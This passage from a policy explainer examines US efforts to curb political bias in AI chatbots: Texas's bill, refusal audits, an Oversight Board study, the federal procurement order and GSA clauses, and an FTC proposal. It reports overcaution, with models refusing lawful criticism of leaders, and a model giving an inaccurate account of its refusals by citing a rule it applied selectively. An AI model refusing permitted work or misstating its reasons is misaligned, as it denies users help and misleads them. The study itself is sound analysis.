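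A score is better evidence of what a company knew. If a developer ran the 200-pair test, saw the 14 refusals against four and released the chatbot without looking into them, it could hardly claim later that the imbalance was a surprise. If a court treated such knowledge as intent, which the Texas bill as introduced left open, the state could use a company's own test results against it, and the safest advice from the company's lawyers would be not to test at all.

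## When a refusal counts as discrimination

Eight of the 18 one-sided refusals in the 200-pair example fell under a company safety rule, and the evidence of slant disappeared when the auditor excluded them. A law against viewpoint discrimination has to specify whether auditors may exclude such refusals. If they may, a company can protect a political choice by calling it a safety rule. If they must count them, an ordinary rule against harassment becomes evidence of discrimination whenever one side's supporters break it more often.

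### How a chatbot comes to decline a request

AI companies limit what their chatbots write through written policies, training and separate filters, and many use all three.

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, and the company can act against customers who break it. A behavior document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes how the model should answer. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks rules by who can change them. No customer or user can override a "root" rule. The lowest-ranked rules, called "guidelines", depend on context, so a user who asks the model to talk like a pirate implicitly allows it to swear. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI therefore treats refusal as the safe choice, but refusing may itself violate a ban on viewpoint discrimination.

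Political balance ranks well below the root rules. The AI blogger Mowshowitz listed rules from an earlier version of the Model Spec in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In that list, the instruction to "assume an objective point of view" is at user level, so a user can override it by asking for a one-sided essay.

Developers then train the model to follow such rules by rewarding it for declining some requests and answering others. The model learns a tendency, so it may decline a request once and answer it the next time. It may also comply only partly, for example by writing an affectionate poem about a senator when the user asked for a mocking one. This is a kind of refusal, but an auditor who searches for the words "I can't" will miss it.

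Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers that work alongside the model to look for signs of policy violations, and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. Anthropic also wrote 300 harmful election requests, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material, to test whether its models could tell them apart. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or with about one mistake in 600. Most of the prompts were probably clear cases, given such high scores. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tries to build an influence campaign step by step, Opus 4.7 scored 94 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 percent.

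### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI allow

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the new version organizes the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says objectivity is still the default on politics unless a user asks the model to take a side. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow them.

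The firm limits are mostly unchanged. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions of the spec and found the same "red lines", which forbid using the models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes", among other things. The earlier list also prohibited helping with the targeted manipulation of political views and producing hateful content directed at protected groups. A user can therefore get a persuasive essay for either party, but the model has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation.

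Anthropic used to avoid most such decisions. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) says company policy prohibited all political campaigning and lobbying, regardless of side. The company has since dropped that ban. Its *Usage policy update* describes the old prohibitions as broad, and Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses replaced them. By April 2026, Anthropic prohibited deceptive campaigns, fake digital content meant to influence political discourse, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting.

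The change gave users more help but made the policy harder to apply evenly. Claude now has to recognize deception as well as the campaign material the old policy covered, and rival campaigns regularly accuse each other of deception.

xAI gives users the most control, at least on paper. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a report by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, quotes xAI's aim to "maximize" user control. The promise has limits. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI instructs users to obey local laws, and its 2025 instructions let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective question.

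### Lawful speech outside the Texas exemptions

The exemptions in the introduced Texas bill left out material that companies often restrict although it is usually lawful in the United States. Much of it has a political side:

- **Slurs.** People disagree about which words are slurs, particularly words for transgender people and for immigrants without legal status.
- **Harassment short of a threat.** Twenty insulting messages to a county election official could be a protest or a campaign of intimidation, depending on who sends them and how.
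- **False voting information.** A wrong election date is plainly false. A leaflet claiming that mail voting invites fraud may combine facts, exaggeration and opinion.
- **Medical falsehoods.** A false claim about a vaccine's side effects is medical, but it becomes part of a political argument when someone uses it to oppose a vaccine mandate.

A company that declined any of these requests would have had to argue that it had not intended to limit anyone's expression, or that politics was not its only reason for refusing. Neither would have been a complete defense to a claim under subsection (b), the ban that covers online services.

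The House committee's later exemption for published terms of service would have protected all four kinds of restriction.

### One rule with unequal results

Suppose a company forbids false statements about how to vote and enforces the rule with a filter. Its chatbot receives 1,000 election requests from supporters of each of two parties. The filter blocks 90 percent of the requests that break the rule and 2 percent of those that don't.

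| | Party A's supporters | Party B's supporters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests that break the rule | 100 | 50 |
| Correctly blocked | 90 | 45 |
| Requests that comply with the rule | 900 | 950 |
| Wrongly blocked | 18 | 19 |
| Total blocked | 108 | 64 |

The filter blocks 69 percent more requests from Party A's supporters. But a harmless request has the same 2 percent chance of being blocked whoever sends it, and the totals differ only because Party A's supporters break the rule more often.

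Now suppose the filter is less accurate on the vocabulary Party A's supporters use and wrongly blocks 4 percent of their harmless requests. Their total of blocked requests rises only from 108 to 126, but the system now has a real defect, because a harmless request from a Party A supporter is twice as likely to be blocked as one from a Party B supporter.

**An effects standard** is based on results, regardless of motive. If it counts all refusals, both versions of the filter violate it. If it counts only the harmless requests that the filter blocks, the 2 percent version passes and the 4 percent version fails. Counting only harmless requests is fairer, but it relies on the company's definition of a false statement. If that definition were slanted, the first row of the table would include the wrong requests, and every later figure would be wrong too.

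Legal standards that judge a rule by its effects usually allow a defense. In US employment law, an employer whose hiring test screens out more applicants of one race can try to show that the test is necessary for the job. The Texas bill, as introduced, had no similar defense for safety rules, so a court applying subsection (b) by its effects would have had to create one or find that the 108-to-64 filter violated the subsection.

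**An intent standard** is based on why the company acted. Neither version of the filter violates it if the company only wanted to stop false voting information. The company does violate it if it adopted the rule because the rule would block more of Party A's requests. If the company discovers the 4 percent error rate and doesn't correct it, whether it violates the standard depends on whether knowledge counts as intent.

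**A "based solely on" standard** excuses even some deliberate discrimination. Suppose the company switches the filter off for Party B's supporters. It then blocks a false leaflet from Party A's side but allows the same leaflet from Party B's side, so politics made the difference. But the blocked leaflet broke the rule, so on a literal reading politics was not the sole reason for refusing it. A court could avoid that result by asking why the company treated the two sides differently instead of why it refused the leaflet, but the Texas bill did not tell courts to do so.

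| What the company does | Intent standard | Effects standard | "Based solely on" standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies a safety rule evenly, and one side breaks it more often | No violation | Violation if all refusals count | No violation |
| Uses a filter that makes more mistakes about one side | No violation, unless knowledge is enough | Violation | No violation |
| Enforces a safety rule against one side only | Violation | Violation | Probably no violation on a literal reading |
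| Picks a rule in order to hurt one side, then applies it evenly | Violation, but hard to prove | Violation if all refusals count | Probably no violation if the rule has any other purpose |

An intent standard best fits most people's idea of discrimination, but it is the hardest to enforce from outside the company. An effects standard requires only the chatbot's answers as evidence, but it would count the company in the first row as discriminating, even though that company has arguably done nothing wrong.

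### Refusals to criticize national leaders

The Oversight Board's large study of unequal refusals compares countries instead of US parties. In March 2026 the researchers sent seven prompts to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two prompts asked for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a government. The last two asked for an argument justifying violence against a leader or institution and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

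The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, they named four targets: a leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. They sent every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address. Of 14,000 planned requests, 13,524 produced a usable response.

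On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

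The averages hide large differences between models. The Oversight Board gives these refusal rates for eight of the ten:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

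GPT-5.2 refused almost a quarter of the requests but treated the two groups alike, while Llama 4 Maverick refused fewer overall but treated the groups very differently. An auditor looking for discrimination would be more worried about Llama, although an Australian who wants a protest flyer about Chile would get more help from it.

Claude Sonnet 4's explanations for its refusals are the most relevant to a viewpoint rule. It declined all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, explaining at least once that it could not write one about him "or any other political leader". It declined four of five about Turkey's president, once saying that the restriction covered any political figure "regardless of country". Yet it produced the flyer every time for requests about Donald Trump and King Charles. If Anthropic had a rule against such flyers about any political leader, the model applied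 it selectively. The researchers could find no such rule, and they warn that a model's account of its own behavior is unreliable. An investigator should therefore not treat a chatbot's stated safety reason as the company's reason or as an admission of wrongdoing.

The measurements are fairly solid. An automated classifier separated refusals from compliance and agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample of 390 responses. It counted a neutral or flattering flyer as a refusal, so it also caught polite evasion. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust, but Meta's model did not do well, so the funding probably didn't affect the result. Some model names seem to be swapped in the report's table on Taiwan, because several rows match the text only if the Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT labels are switched.

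A larger gap in the study's evidence on viewpoint discrimination is that it never asked for a flyer praising a leader. A model that declines to write any flyer about Thailand's king restricts a subject, but one that writes an admiring flyer and declines a critical one restricts an opinion. The opinion prompts offer a little evidence on this. DeepSeek-V3 answered 60 of them about China, and all 60 answers favored the authorities. Across all models, though, the refusal rate for opinion prompts was 41 percent in both groups of places.

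#### What caused the difference

The researchers could not determine the cause. They had switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, which leaves the training text, the companies' post-training and any deliberate restrictions as possible causes. Taiwan complicates the simplest explanation, that models have absorbed each country's speech laws. It does not punish criticism of its leaders, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, against 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to avoid disputes that involve China, whichever government the user wants to criticize.

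Other research suggests that training text can carry a government's influence without anyone at the AI company intending it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a *Nature* study in which ChatGPT said China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but said it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots.

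Under an effects standard, the results for five of the eight models in the table would be evidence of discrimination. Under an intent standard, the study doesn't prove discrimination by any company, although a company that has read it can no longer claim to be unaware of the results. A claim under the Texas definition would probably fail either way, because the models had no information about the user's own politics.

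Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the refusals censorship. He contrasts this evidence with the FTC's proposal on ideological distortion, in which he says all but one of the examples are hypothetical. The comparison of evidence is fair, but the study did not test whether models favor one American party over another, which is what most US proposals concern, and newer models have replaced several of those it tested.

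### When preventing harm conflicts with equal treatment

Section 551.051 of the Texas bill, as introduced, also prohibited intentionally developing or deploying an AI system "to incite or encourage" a person to harm themselves, harm someone else or engage in crime.

A company could usually obey both this section and the viewpoint ban, because the ban exempted illegal speech and incitement to imminent lawless action. But "encourage" is broader than "incite", and Americans may lawfully argue in general terms that people should break a law. A chatbot that writes such an argument might be encouraging crime, even though the argument falls outside the exemptions.

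Suppose a company declines every request to encourage crime. It will decline a poster from the left that urges neighbors to shelter immigrants who are in the country illegally, and one from the right that urges gun owners to defy a registration law, because the conduct each encourages may be a crime. The rule doesn't block the opposing posters, which urge people to report those immigrants or register their guns. It favors neither party consistently, but on any given issue it favors people who support the current law, because they don't need to urge anyone to break it.

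Section 551.051 applied only to systems intentionally built or deployed to encourage harm or crime. A general-purpose chatbot is not such a system, so the section did not require the company to decline. A cautious lawyer would still recommend declining, since refusing the posters would look safer than defending them. The viewpoint ban made that advice riskier but did not establish which duty took priority.

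Self-harm filters create a similar difficulty. An essay in favor of legal assisted dying shares more words with a message from a suicidal person than an essay against it does. Companies have good reason to set these filters cautiously, because missing a suicidal user is far worse than blocking an essay, but a cautious filter will wrongly block more essays in favor of assisted dying than against it. This is permissible under an intent standard, but applying an effects standard would require weighing the imbalance against the severity of the harm the filter is meant to prevent.

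Some of the refusals in the Oversight Board's study also had a plausible safety rationale. When models advised against protesting a restrictive government, their reasoning mentioned risk in 133 of 232 cases, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. Someone who hands out a flyer against Thailand's king in Bangkok could go to prison, and the model may have no information about where the user is. A better response than refusing everyone would be to write the flyer and mention the Thai law, which would warn users in Thailand and still help those elsewhere.

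OpenAI's newest rules may make such cases more common. According to Mowshowitz, the revised Model Spec puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" as a purpose of its root rules. Australian law is the natural one to apply to an Australian criticizing the Thai king, and a model that applies Thai law instead will spread Thailand's restriction to other countries. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised to be transparent when it significantly adapts a model's behavior to local law. The Oversight Board wants companies to go further and tell users when a legal restriction affects an answer and which country imposed it.

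### Hidden politics and constant lawsuits

Supporters of a viewpoint ban can point out that safety rules contain political choices that users never see. Somebody decides which words are slurs, which medical claims are false and when persuasion becomes manipulation. OpenAI recognizes part of the danger, writing that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to obey instructions according to its own view of what is good for society. Instead, it has models follow a published chain of command. But OpenAI also writes the rules at the top of that chain, including those on hate and manipulation, so it still adjudicates some morality. Publishing the rules lets outsiders argue about them, but it doesn't prove that the model applies them evenly.

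Opponents can reply that almost any safety rule affects one side more than the other on some issue. If unequal effects were enough to prove discrimination, companies would need a legal defense for every rule. The Texas bill, as introduced, would have let the attorney general, an elected politician, demand a company's records after one complaint. Companies would also claim a constitutional right to set such rules, but even one that expected to win might prefer to change its chatbot rather than defend the rule.

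The company could do so by making its chatbot refuse more, for example by returning to a rule like Anthropic's 2024 ban on all campaign material. The chatbot would then not discriminate against any candidate, but users on both sides would lose a useful tool. Or the company could remove the safety rules so that the chatbot refuses less. The two models in the Oversight Board's study that never refused political criticism, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, also complied most often with the requests involving violence. They refused 73 and 72 percent of those requests, respectively, while every other model refused more than 90 percent.

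The study does not show that equal treatment requires weaker safety rules. GPT-5.2 treated restrictive and permissive places alike and refused over 97 percent of the violent requests, but it also declined almost a quarter of the requests for lawful criticism. None of the ten models helped with nearly all the criticism while also treating the governments alike and declining nearly all the violent requests. Safety rules can be unequal too. Grok 4 Fast refused 89 percent of violent requests about restrictive places and 61 percent about permissive ones. xAI could close that gap by refusing more of the violent requests about permissive places, without refusing any more lawful criticism.

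A narrower law could let companies choose their safety rules but require them to apply each rule evenly. An auditor would change the party or leader named in a refused request and check whether the chatbot still refused. Claude Sonnet 4's supposed rule against criticizing any political leader would fail this test because the chatbot would stop refusing when the leader was Donald Trump. A published rule against false voting dates would pass if the chatbot refused to write leaflets with false dates for either party, even if one party requested more of them. The test would miss a company that chose a rule in order to block certain people and then enforced it evenly.

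## Neutrality as a condition of selling to the US government

On July 23, 2025, a month after Texas enacted HB 149 without its viewpoint ban, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order imposes no duties on companies that sell nothing to the government.

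### What the order requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), published in the Federal Register, sets out a truth-seeking principle under which models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory".

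Under the ideological neutrality principle, models "shall be neutral, nonpartisan tools" and may not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user prompted those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

The order's truth-seeking requirement is a duty of accuracy, and its ideological neutrality requirement is closest to a duty to express no opinion. The order doesn't mention helping each side equally well, so if a model writes a strong speech for one candidate and a weak one for the opponent, an agency that objected would have to argue that the model is not a "neutral" tool.

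The exception is broad. A chatbot may write an essay against affirmative action for a federal speechwriter who asks for one, because the user prompted that judgment. A developer may also build in its own judgment if users can easily find out about it. Section 4 of the order supports this reading, since it lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. To this extent the order is a disclosure rule, like the two kinds of transparency on Fisher and colleagues' list of approximations.

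However, the exception applies only to the sentence about encoding judgments. The sentence requiring neutral tools has no exception, so an agency could reject a model even if the vendor disclosed its slant. The order is also unclear about who has to see the disclosure. The exception refers to the end user, but a vendor would normally give its documents to the agency's contracting staff, and the employee or citizen typing questions might never see them.

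As in the Texas bill, the word "intentionally" excludes a slant that a model picked up from its training text without anyone planning it.

The order's opening section calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. It defines DEI, for AI purposes, to include:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how models represent races and sexes in their outputs
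- incorporating "concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism"
- discriminating by race or sex

The order gives three examples of models that went wrong, without naming the models. One generated pictures that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples concern images, although the binding part of the order covers only models that respond in natural language.

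### What agencies ask of vendors

The order gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to issue instructions, and OMB took three weeks longer. On December 11, 2025, its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to make compliance with both principles a term of every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, to amend existing contracts before extending them. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

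Vought restated the ideological neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The memorandum does not apply to national security systems, although it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems. Agencies also need not apply it to models they get under free, open-source licenses.

An agency must request at least four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers training, known risks and test scores
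- tutorials, guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles

Large developers such as Anthropic already publish most of this.

An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that chatbots serving the public may need this extra scrutiny. The agency can then request system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results and methods of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. It can also ask about any changes made to satisfy a non-federal government, so a vendor might have to reveal a setting it adopted to comply with a state or European law. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

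The memorandum sets no passing score. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is serious because the results of bias tests depend so much on the method. A vendor could submit results from whichever test its model does best on, and an agency without its own testers might accept them.

Under the memorandum, agencies should label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label could also help the government recover triple damages under the False Claims Act if a vendor knowingly makes false statements material to payment, for example about its system prompt.

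### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which many other agencies buy. During 2026 it wrote three versions of a standard AI clause, nearly removing the neutrality requirement in the process.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) kept the order's reference to DEI and its ban on encoding ideological judgments but left out the exception for judgments that users request or can see. A separate provision barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". If an official asked for a partisan essay, refusing might violate this provision, but writing the essay might count as encoding a partisan judgment.

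GSA published a second draft on June 17. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, found that this draft dropped the ban on refusals and the reference to DEI but made the neutrality duty stricter. Contractors would have had to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft required only "commercial efforts". The new draft also listed possible sources of slant, including training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. The government could run its own tests at any time and had to disclose them only if it used the results against the contractor.

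Software companies objected that nobody could guarantee this. BSA, their trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones. Palantir, a data analysis company, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA issued the final clause in late September. The clause does not ban "partisan or ideological judgments", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend use of the model at any time.

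| Text | Names DEI | Vendor's duty on bias | Vendor's liability for decommissioning costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order, July 2025 | Yes | Model must comply with both principles | Yes, after a reasonable time to fix the problem |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | "Commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Reasonable costs, without a cap |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Ensure compliance | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer sets |
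| GSA final clause, September 2026 | No | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity | Capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

The final clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation, which departs from GSA's usual regulations and serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature. The clause also overrides the contractor's terms of service where the two conflict. By contrast, the Texas House committee exempted whatever a company's published terms prohibited.

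The order still requires agencies to put both principles into their contracts despite GSA's retreat, so an agency that buys through GSA probably needs to add its own neutrality terms. The Pentagon did this the day after the GSA clause took effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies three templates: a form for choosing which disclosures to require, wording for solicitations, and wording for contracts. Pentagon offices may adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

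### One vendor's sale

Suppose a company wants to sell the Department of Education a chatbot that answers the public's questions about student loans. The order is worth $4 million and goes through a GSA contract that includes the final clause. The department adds both principles to its solicitation.

The company first sends the four minimum items. The chatbot will serve the public, so the department also asks for the system prompt, a description of the filters, and bias test results. The system prompt includes these instructions:

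1. Use the department's published rules to answer questions about repayment.
2. On contested political questions, describe the main positions without taking one.
3. When users ask why borrowers fall behind, mention the effects of systemic racism.

The department will probably object only to the third instruction. The company wrote it deliberately, it adds a claim the user didn't ask about, and it involves an idea the order names. The simplest way to comply is to delete the line from the department's version, which doesn't affect other customers.

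The company could instead keep the line and disclose the prompt. Giving the prompt to the department may satisfy Section 4 of the order, but publishing it on the chatbot's page would be safer because the end users are borrowers. Even if disclosure satisfies the order, the department could still find that the answers contain "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend the chatbot under the GSA clause.

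Next, the company runs a paired-prompt test and submits the results along with its method. The test should include questions that borrowers ask, because a high score on essays about gun control is weak evidence that a loan chatbot will answer borrowers neutrally. The department can then run its own tests on the product.

Once the chatbot is in service, the company has seven days to tell the government about any material change that significantly increases bias, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. A new version of the underlying model could trigger the seven-day notice, so the company needs to repeat its bias test whenever it updates the model.

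Then a borrower complains that the chatbot praised one party's plan for loan forgiveness, and the department asks the company to fix it. If the cause is a remaining instruction, the company can delete it and keep the contract. If the cause is the model's training, the company can add an instruction to avoid comparing the parties' plans, though this may not work every time. If the company refuses to do anything, the department can terminate the contract and charge the company up to $1 million, or 25 percent of the order, for removing the chatbot.

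A reseller would find all this harder because it may never have seen the system prompt. Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can disclose or change depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate, and tells agencies to take that into account.

### A neutrality rule that names one side's ideas

The order forbids favoring ideological dogmas but names only DEI, which conservatives oppose far more than liberals do. The administration justifies singling out DEI in the order as a matter of accuracy, saying that DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". The order's three examples are meant to show models putting ideology before facts or treating races unequally. The order introduces DEI with the words "such as", so DEI is only an example and the rule also covers conservative dogmas.

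Some items on the order's list can be applied neutrally. A ban on distorting facts about race can cover distortions from any political side, and a model that celebrates the achievements of every race except one fails a test of equal help, whichever race it leaves out. But scholars and voters disagree about critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The order treats a model's use of these ideas as a form of bias and names no opposing idea, such as the belief that discrimination no longer holds anyone back.

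Rozado and Tetlock's turnabout test can be applied by imagining a similar order from a Democratic president. It might tell agencies to avoid models that favor "ideological dogmas such as nationalism", and define nationalism to include colorblindness, border security and American exceptionalism. Few supporters of the present order would call that order neutral, even if its binding sentences also banned every other dogma.

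The one-sided list can also change answers to factual questions. Suppose an employee asks why Black families have less wealth on average than white families. Economists point to inheritance, income, home ownership and discrimination, and disagree about how much each contributes. An accurate answer has to mention discrimination, but an official could read the mention as incorporating the concept of systemic racism. A vendor worried about this might train its model to leave discrimination out. That answer would violate the truth-seeking principle, but officials would be less likely to notice because the order includes no example of such an error.

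OMB made its version neutral in wording by dropping the words "such as DEI". But that version still implements the order, and officials can consult the order's opening section to decide what counts as a dogma. The change helps, but it does not ensure that agencies will enforce the rule evenly.

Critics have the same worry about the final GSA clause. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that officials could label content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with the company behind it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even "accuracy" and "objectivity" leave officials some room to pressure a vendor, but he expects the shorter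 clause to do much less harm than the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" when GSA removed most references to the principles. She thinks the changes show that the requirement was unworkable, both technically and as a contract term.

### The freedom of a buyer and its limits

The order itself distinguishes buying from regulating. It states that the government should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. (The FTC's proposal, which advocacy groups trace to Executive Order 14365, does concern privately sold models.)

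The Department of Education, like any buyer, has to decide what a good answer looks like before it selects a loan chatbot. When the chatbot speaks for the department, its answers may be the government's own speech. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court compared the government to a private business that can decide whom to deal with and on what terms. A vendor can refuse those terms and still sell to everyone else, but it has to obey a regulation or leave the market.

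The First Amendment still limits the conditions the government can attach to its money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government forbid abortion counseling in family planning projects that it funded, partly because clinics could still offer it separately with other money. Congress later required groups that received money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down that requirement for American groups because it controlled what they could say outside the funded program.

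These cases involved grants, and the government probably has more freedom when it makes a purchase, because it receives the product. The distinction still matters for AI contracts, because a term about the chatbot the department uses defines what it is buying, while a term about the company's public chatbot would use the contract to control speech the department isn't buying.

| Demand on the vendor | What it affects | Likely result in court |
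| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a line from the department's system prompt | The department's chatbot | Lawful |
| Pass a bias test on the department's chatbot | The department's chatbot | Lawful, unless the test is a pretext for punishing the company's views |
| Train the underlying model differently | Often every customer's chatbot | Uncertain |
| Remove the same line from the public version | The public's chatbot | Probably unconstitutional |
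| Stop criticizing the administration's AI policy | The company's own speech | Probably unconstitutional |

The last row follows from *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), in which a Kansas trash hauler said he had lost his county contract for criticizing the county's board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects existing contractors from such retaliation, but that courts must weigh the contractor's free speech interests against the government's interests as a buyer. It did not decide whether this protection covers companies bidding for their first contract.

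Training is the hardest case because companies usually build one model and sell it to everyone. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that agencies get 40 percent off usage across Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase. A vendor on such terms might find it cheaper to retrain the shared model than to maintain a second one for the government, and the public would then get the government's preferred answers too. The order encourages this by requiring models "developed in accordance with" its principles, and GSA's final clause requires contractors to make reasonable efforts in both training and configuring the model.

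The government would reply that it never asked for changes to the public version, and that a company's decision to save money by selling one product isn't censorship, just as a truck maker might put the army's preferred brakes in every truck. The company's best precedent is *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that accepted federal grants. Under the ban, even a station that got 1 percent of its income from the grants could not editorialize with its other money, because the law gave it no way to separate its editorials from its grant-funded work.

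AI companies can usually separate the version of a model they sell to the government from their public chatbot. Fine-tuning a copy of a model for federal customers costs far less than training a new one, and changing its system prompt costs almost nothing. A court would therefore probably uphold a contract term that a vendor can satisfy with a government version. The vendor would have a much better case if the agency rejected that version because of how the company's public chatbot answers.

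## Undisclosed slant as consumer deception

A company can avoid the government's purchasing terms by selling its chatbot only to other customers, but consumer-protection law still applies to those sales. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposed on July 1, 2026, would treat hidden ideological aims in AI systems as a form of deception.

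In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the FTC to issue a statement addressing state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The proposed statement addresses those laws, but it also covers companies that alter their models for their own reasons. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) asked businesses and consumers about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to publish the proposal.

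A policy statement explains how an agency intends to apply existing law and creates no new duties for companies. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a guide to the proposal by the law firm BCLP, describes such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

### From an advertisement to a violation

The FTC's argument starts with marketing and has five steps:

1. AI companies tell the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
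2. Users therefore expect a system to aim for accuracy and for whatever they asked it to do.
3. A company that secretly steers its system toward another aim, such as an ideological one, defeats that expectation.
4. This is likely to mislead users about something that matters to them, so it is probably a deceptive practice under Section 5.
5. The company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing the other aim clearly.

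The legal test for deception comes from the Deception Statement, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a House committee. A company violates Section 5 if it says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes in its comments that the FTC does not have to show that any particular customer was fooled.

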